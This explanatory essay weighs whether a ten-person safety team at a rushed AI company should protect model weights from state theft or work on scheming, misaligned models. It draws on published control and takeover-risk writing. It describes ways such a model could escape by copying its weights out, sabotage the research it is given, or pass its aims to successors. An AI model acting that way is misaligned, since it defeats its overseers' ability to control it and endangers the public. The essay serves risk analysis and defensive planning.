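Most of the protections described so far require a decision by a company's leaders or a government. Many of the people who worry most about advanced AI cannot make those decisions. They work in small teams inside companies that are in a hurry, and they have to choose how to use their limited time. They could try to make the weights harder for a state to steal, or they could work on misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend. Researchers worry most about scheming, in which a model hides such aims and cooperates until it can act on them.

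### The team in question

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research described a small safety team in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). Redwood studies AI control, which means measures that should prevent serious harm even if a model is misaligned. Shlegeris distinguishes four regimes by how much a developer will do about the danger from misaligned models.

In the "safety case" regime, the developer wants a strong argument that the risk is very low. Shlegeris takes this to mean less than a 1 percent chance that the developer's models escape in their first year of use, and less than 5 percent even if a model tries hard to defeat the protections. A rushed but reasonable developer cares about the risk but has too little time to be careful. A rushed and unreasonable developer is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them. In an "existential war", the developer sees losing to its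 enemy as just as bad as losing to its own AI.

The ten people work for a rushed and unreasonable developer. The company sometimes talks about AI risk but does not take misaligned models seriously. It lets staff start their own projects, so the ten can install safety measures as long as the company finds it easier to leave the team alone than to fire them. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them having 3 percent of the company's computing power. If a measure makes somebody else's work harder, the company will remove it. The team can still build something complicated if nobody outside the team has to deal with it.

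Shlegeris suggests that a small safety team could gather concrete evidence of the danger, install measures that make an escape or another disaster less likely, and do research towards a model that people could safely trust with important decisions. The list does not include preventing theft by states, although some measures against escape would also hinder a thief.

He thinks this could happen with one careless company clearly ahead of the rest, or with several companies level and at least some of them careless. Which case occurs affects how much a small team can achieve by preventing theft.

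### How much time each plan assumes

Ryan Greenblatt, who developed many of these ideas with Shlegeris, sorts the possibilities by political will in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). He also describes a Plan E, in which hardly anybody is trying.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | 10 years |
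| B | The US government, which secures a lead | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading AI company, which spends its own lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company | Little or none of the company's lead |
| E | Almost nobody | None |

Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7 percent under Plan A and 75 percent under Plan E. These are one researcher's guesses, but the gap between them reflects how much he thinks the risk depends on whether anyone with power wants to act. He concludes that most effort should go into Plans C and D.

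Shlegeris's ten people are in Plan D, and even Plan C would leave a great deal of risk. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a 2026 summary of a rough draft by Greenblatt and a co-author, describes a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months whose leaders would slow down for several months. The draft still calls a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome. In Plan D, the company might keep training more capable models whatever its safety team thinks, so the team might have to finish its most important research on a more dangerous model than it would have chosen.

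A company following Plan C can use part of its lead to work on security and part to work on misaligned models. Ten people in Plan D have no such lead, so any time they spend on one problem leaves less for the other.

### Which security goals survive a short deadline

In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research considers a company that expects to build human-level AI by 2027 and will follow his advice if doing so delays it by no more than three months. He says the company must at least secure its weights at SL4 or better by the time a model can replace a top researcher, and ensure that the first model that greatly speeds up safety research is not scheming successfully. He does not expect the company to implement every SL5 measure within two or three years, so he wants it to choose the most important ones.

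In *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases* (2025), Greenblatt considers whether a company could show, with arguments others can check, that it is very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe. He suggests limiting this risk to 0.25 percent over the company's lifetime. For a model that outperforms top experts at nearly all intellectual work, he thinks such an argument would very likely require SL5, and that even a 5 percent limit would probably require it. He thinks no company is likely to reach SL5 within four years, particularly without crippling its productivity. He therefore gives companies less than a 20 percent chance of making these arguments successfully if they build such a model in that time, and advises people to plan for the rushed regimes.

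Greenblatt allows that weaker security might be enough if stealing the model would save a thief little time or money, or if fear of American retaliation deterred the theft.

Both men treat security as essential, but they write about what a whole company needs. Almost two years after Hobbhahn set SL4 as a minimum, outside reviews reportedly put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. A company may badly need SL4 even if a team of ten employees can do little to achieve it.

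### The case for misaligned models first

Strong security against theft by states slows many of a company's researchers, so under Shlegeris's conditions the company would soon remove it. But the safety team can read records of what the company's AI agents did the previous day, or use its own computers to study whether a model has hidden aims, without changing how anyone else works.

Ten people would also be a small addition compared with the about 150 engineers Anthropic moved to security and related work in April. In a company that doesn't take misalignment seriously, those ten may be the only people working on it.

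Other people already want better security. Companies want to keep their products from competitors, and former national security officials have called for government help or binding rules. By contrast, the leaders of Shlegeris's imaginary company see little reason to pay for protection against their own models.

This argument shows that ten more people would make less difference in security, but it doesn't show that security is being handled well. An older essay, *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI*, lists information security as one of four main ways to help and says that people trying to reduce existential risk seem to give it little emphasis. More people work on the problem now, but those people still want more than companies have been willing to do. Nevo's point that companies have too little incentive to buy protection also applies.

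A better argument for putting misaligned models first is that protecting one company's weights may prevent little if a state can steal a similar model from another company. If a company stops its own model from causing a disaster, that model won't cause the disaster somewhere else. Shlegeris advises staff at a careless company with equally advanced rivals to focus on preventing their own company from causing a catastrophe, and to leave research for everyone's benefit to people at other companies. If the careless company is far ahead, however, a thief can't get an equally good model elsewhere, so protecting its weights is worth much more.

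Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* puts the chance that foreign governments will try to steal the technology at roughly 80 percent and the chance of scheming at roughly 25 percent, with a question mark after both figures. It judges that scheming would be worse if it happened. Given those probabilities, scheming is the larger danger overall if it would do more than 3.2 times as much expected harm, when it happens, as an attempted theft.

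Redwood Research does not estimate how much worse scheming would be. A factor above 3.2 is plausible for a model that runs much of a company's research, because it could pass its aims on to its successors. Greenblatt writes that theft by a foreign adversary would not be an existential catastrophe in itself, though it might make one substantially more likely. But the harm from spying depends on what the thief does next, which nobody can estimate well.

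### The case for security first

Many control measures run on the developer's computers, so a thief who takes the weights can run the model without them. Hobbhahn argues that other alignment work would achieve far less without good security because nobody could guarantee that whoever held the model was applying that work. A thief who is behind in the race may be especially unwilling to accept a safeguard that slows the model down.

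Greenblatt made a related argument in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* in May 2025. He guessed that a model able to do the work of an entry-level AI researcher might speed up AI research by about 1.5 times, and thought risk might rise a great deal if a hostile or less careful developer got hold of it. His argument has become more urgent since Anthropic declared it had reached its threshold for automated research.

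Theft does not undo all work on misaligned models, though. If the team's research gives a model better aims, those aims are in the weights, and a stolen copy keeps them until the thief trains the model further. The possibility of theft is a good reason not to rely only on monitoring, but a weaker reason to stop studying models' aims.

Lead time is a better argument for starting with security. Hobbhahn points out that some measures take years to develop and don't feel urgent yet, so a company will have them only if it starts early. A safety team can start reviewing agents' records much sooner than a company can move its weights into a new building. Companies may also need more than SL5, as a commenter suggested in reply to *The Checklist*, an older plan by Sam Bowman that expects the weights of transformative AI to be "one of the most sought-after and geopolitically important resources in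 history".

The ten people can't construct that building, but they can ask others to start on cheaper measures. For instance, Hobbhahn wants security staff to get new models about three months before release, to find and fix weaknesses in the company's own systems. He suspects that inertia and office politics usually prevent this. Employees can also help check security. Greenblatt writes that one of the easiest ways is to consider how easily they could steal the weights themselves. If the company's security standard doesn't cover theft by employees, they will find it harder to tell whether the company meets it.

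Security can also take priority because a theft shortens the lead that a responsible company would use for safety work. But slowing down gives up less of that lead if China depends on stolen American work, as Harjas's argument implies. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* suggests that American companies in that position could slow to about the speed China would manage alone and use the extra time for safety. Slowing down in this way would need an agreement, which ten employees can't arrange.

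### An example with invented numbers

Suppose misaligned models have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and theft by states has a 5 percent chance. Suppose also that in a year the team could cut the risk from misaligned models by a fifth or the risk from theft by a fiftieth. Working on misaligned models would then lower the chance of catastrophe by 10 × 0.2 = 2 percentage points, and working on theft would lower it by 5 × 0.02 = 0.1. The table shows when theft should come first, changing one number at a time.

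| Number changed | Starting value | Value that reverses the order |
|---|---|---|
| Danger from misaligned models | 10% | Below 0.5% |
| Share of that danger the team can remove | 20% | Below 1% |
| Danger from theft | 5% | None: even at 100%, the savings would only be equal |
| Share of that danger the team can remove | 2% | Above 40% |

Changing one of the four numbers alone reverses the order only if the change is large, but smaller changes to all four together can also reverse it. If the danger were 5 percent from misaligned models and 20 percent from theft, and the team could remove a tenth of the first or a twentieth of the second, security work would reduce the danger by 1 percentage point and work on misaligned models by only half a point. Someone who thinks scheming is unlikely and has some influence over security could reasonably start with theft.

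The least certain number is the one-fifth reduction in risk. For a model that outperforms top experts, Greenblatt thinks there is about a 25 percent chance that control could not reduce the estimated risk even fourfold without placing more of a burden on the company than it could bear. A fourfold reduction removes three-quarters of the risk, so removing a fifth is modest in comparison. But he is considering what a whole company could do, and ten people with little authority might not manage even a fifth.

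The example also treats the two dangers as separate, although a thief might run the stolen model without the team's monitoring. If the copy caused the catastrophe that the monitoring had prevented at the developer, the monitoring would have achieved nothing. With a 60 percent chance of such a theft, the team's work on misaligned models would save 0.8 points instead of 2, which is still eight times as much as its work on theft would save. Such a theft would have to be more than 95 percent likely before work on theft saved more, because the team can do so little to prevent it.

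### Measures that serve both aims

The choice is less stark than the example suggests, because a spy on the staff and a misaligned model are both insiders who may misuse their legitimate access to the company's systems. In a talk about applying insider-threat work to AI control (*Control & Computer Security*, 2025), Kelly, a retired FBI special agent, described how national security organisations vet people before hiring them, monitor them afterwards and plan how to respond to an incident. Kelly also said that security always means giving up some convenience, which Shlegeris's team cannot ask its colleagues to do.

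The last column of the table is a rough judgement of how much each measure would bother them.

| Measure | Against a state | Against a misaligned model | Burden on colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights | Slows down copying | Slows down a model that tries to copy itself elsewhere | Small if the model is only for internal use |
| Give fewer people and AI agents access to the weights | Leaves fewer employees worth recruiting | Leaves fewer ways for a model to reach its own weights | Large for those who lose access |
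| Keep records of internal use and review them later | May expose an employee who works for a state | May expose a model that breaks its instructions | Small |
| Require approval for large training runs | Hinders a spy who wants to retrain a model | Hinders a model that tries to train another | Moderate |
| Test models for hidden aims | May find aims that a state has planted | May find aims that arose in training | Very small |

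Limits on outgoing data are the best example. Hobbhahn treats theft and escape as two forms of the same failure, since the weights end up outside the company either way. In the invented example, if the security staff agreed to install a limit that removed a tenth of each danger, it would save 1.5 points. If arranging this took the team six months, it would be a better use of that time than the work on misaligned models, which saves 1 point in the same period.

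Work on misaligned models can also help protect against states, though this is less obvious than the reverse. The *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* warns that a hostile outsider might secretly train a loyalty into a model without stealing anything. It suggests that many methods for preventing scheming could also work against these loyalties. A team that studies hidden aims in models might therefore detect a loyalty planted by an intelligence agency.

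These shared measures don't address much of the danger from misaligned models. A model can do harm without escaping the company's servers if it can sabotage the research it is asked to do. Requiring a second person to approve sensitive actions works because very few employees are spies. Copies of a misaligned model may all have the same aims, so approval from another copy gives much less protection. Redwood Research concludes that defences against spies won't be enough against scheming models, although many can be extended to help.

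Companies could guard against spies by replacing employees with AI systems, which would leave fewer people for a foreign state to recruit. But Redwood Research warns that using untrusted models this heavily might remove the risk from spies but create a huge risk from scheming.

### Whether ten people have that much influence

Several commenters on *Ten people on the inside* think Shlegeris expects too much of the team. One writes that he far overestimates the influence and resources of safety staff at a rushed, unreasonable company. Another, drawing on experience at Google, believes that almost any useful measure would change other people's work, because large systems are complicated and even finding out how one works means interrupting the people who run it.

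The commenters also disagree about computing power. Ten researchers out of 1,000 would get 1 percent if it were divided by headcount. One commenter, who had persuaded Shlegeris to use a higher figure, argues that the team could get more than that because some of its work, such as monitoring internal use, would look reasonable to people who don't worry about misaligned models. The critic with experience at Google also starts from 1 percent but expects about 0.3 percent, because safety research needs less computing power than building new models and the company would value it less. Another commenter thinks 3 percent would probably be more than OpenAI promised its former superalignment team. That promise was for 20 percent of the computing power OpenAI had secured when it made the promise, spread over four years. The commenter says OpenAI later withdrew it.

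The critic with experience at Google accepts that reviewing internal use afterwards looks achievable, especially if the team combines it with analysis the company wants. The critic also accepts that useful safety work is possible with 0.3 percent. Both sides agree that the choice of people matters. Ten safety researchers picked at random would probably achieve little, and some members of the team would need to be unusually good at office politics.

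The dispute over friction therefore matters more than the dispute over computing power. If nearly every measure annoys somebody, the team will lose most of its security proposals but keep some monitoring and research. The objection makes work on misaligned models look less valuable than Shlegeris hopes, but it weakens the case for security even more.

It also strengthens the case for having the team gather evidence instead. If the ten have only a tenth of the influence assumed in the example, their work on misaligned models lowers the risk by 0.2 points. Evidence with a 1 percent chance of persuading leaders to accept much stronger precautions, which would lower the risk by 30 points, gives an expected reduction of 0.3 points. Greenblatt's estimates for Plans A and E differ by 68 points, so a 30-point drop is conceivable if the evidence persuades governments as well as one company.

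The company may try to stop such work. One commenter expects a very irresponsible developer to block publication or prevent the research, but also thinks it might distrust evidence from outside. Another warns that the company could keep its departments from sharing information, stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, or move its most advanced project into a small trusted group. In that last case, the ten might not know which model to worry about. The critic with experience at Google replies that information spreads poorly in any fast-moving organisation of more than 1,000 people, even if nobody tries to block it.

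Shlegeris expects many more people worried about these risks to work outside the company than inside it, and he wants the outsiders to develop techniques that need few resources and that the ten insiders can install. If a careless company is clearly ahead, he suggests that responsible companies behind it consider prioritizing research the leader can use over protecting their own models. Outsiders can also write security standards, but somebody inside still has to persuade the company to pay to meet them.

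A ten-person safety team with no authority over anyone else should usually put misaligned models first, along with any measure against both threats that the security staff will accept. The answer would be different for ten people who run the company's security department. They can limit outgoing data and decide who has access to the weights, so they could remove much more than a fiftieth of the danger from theft.
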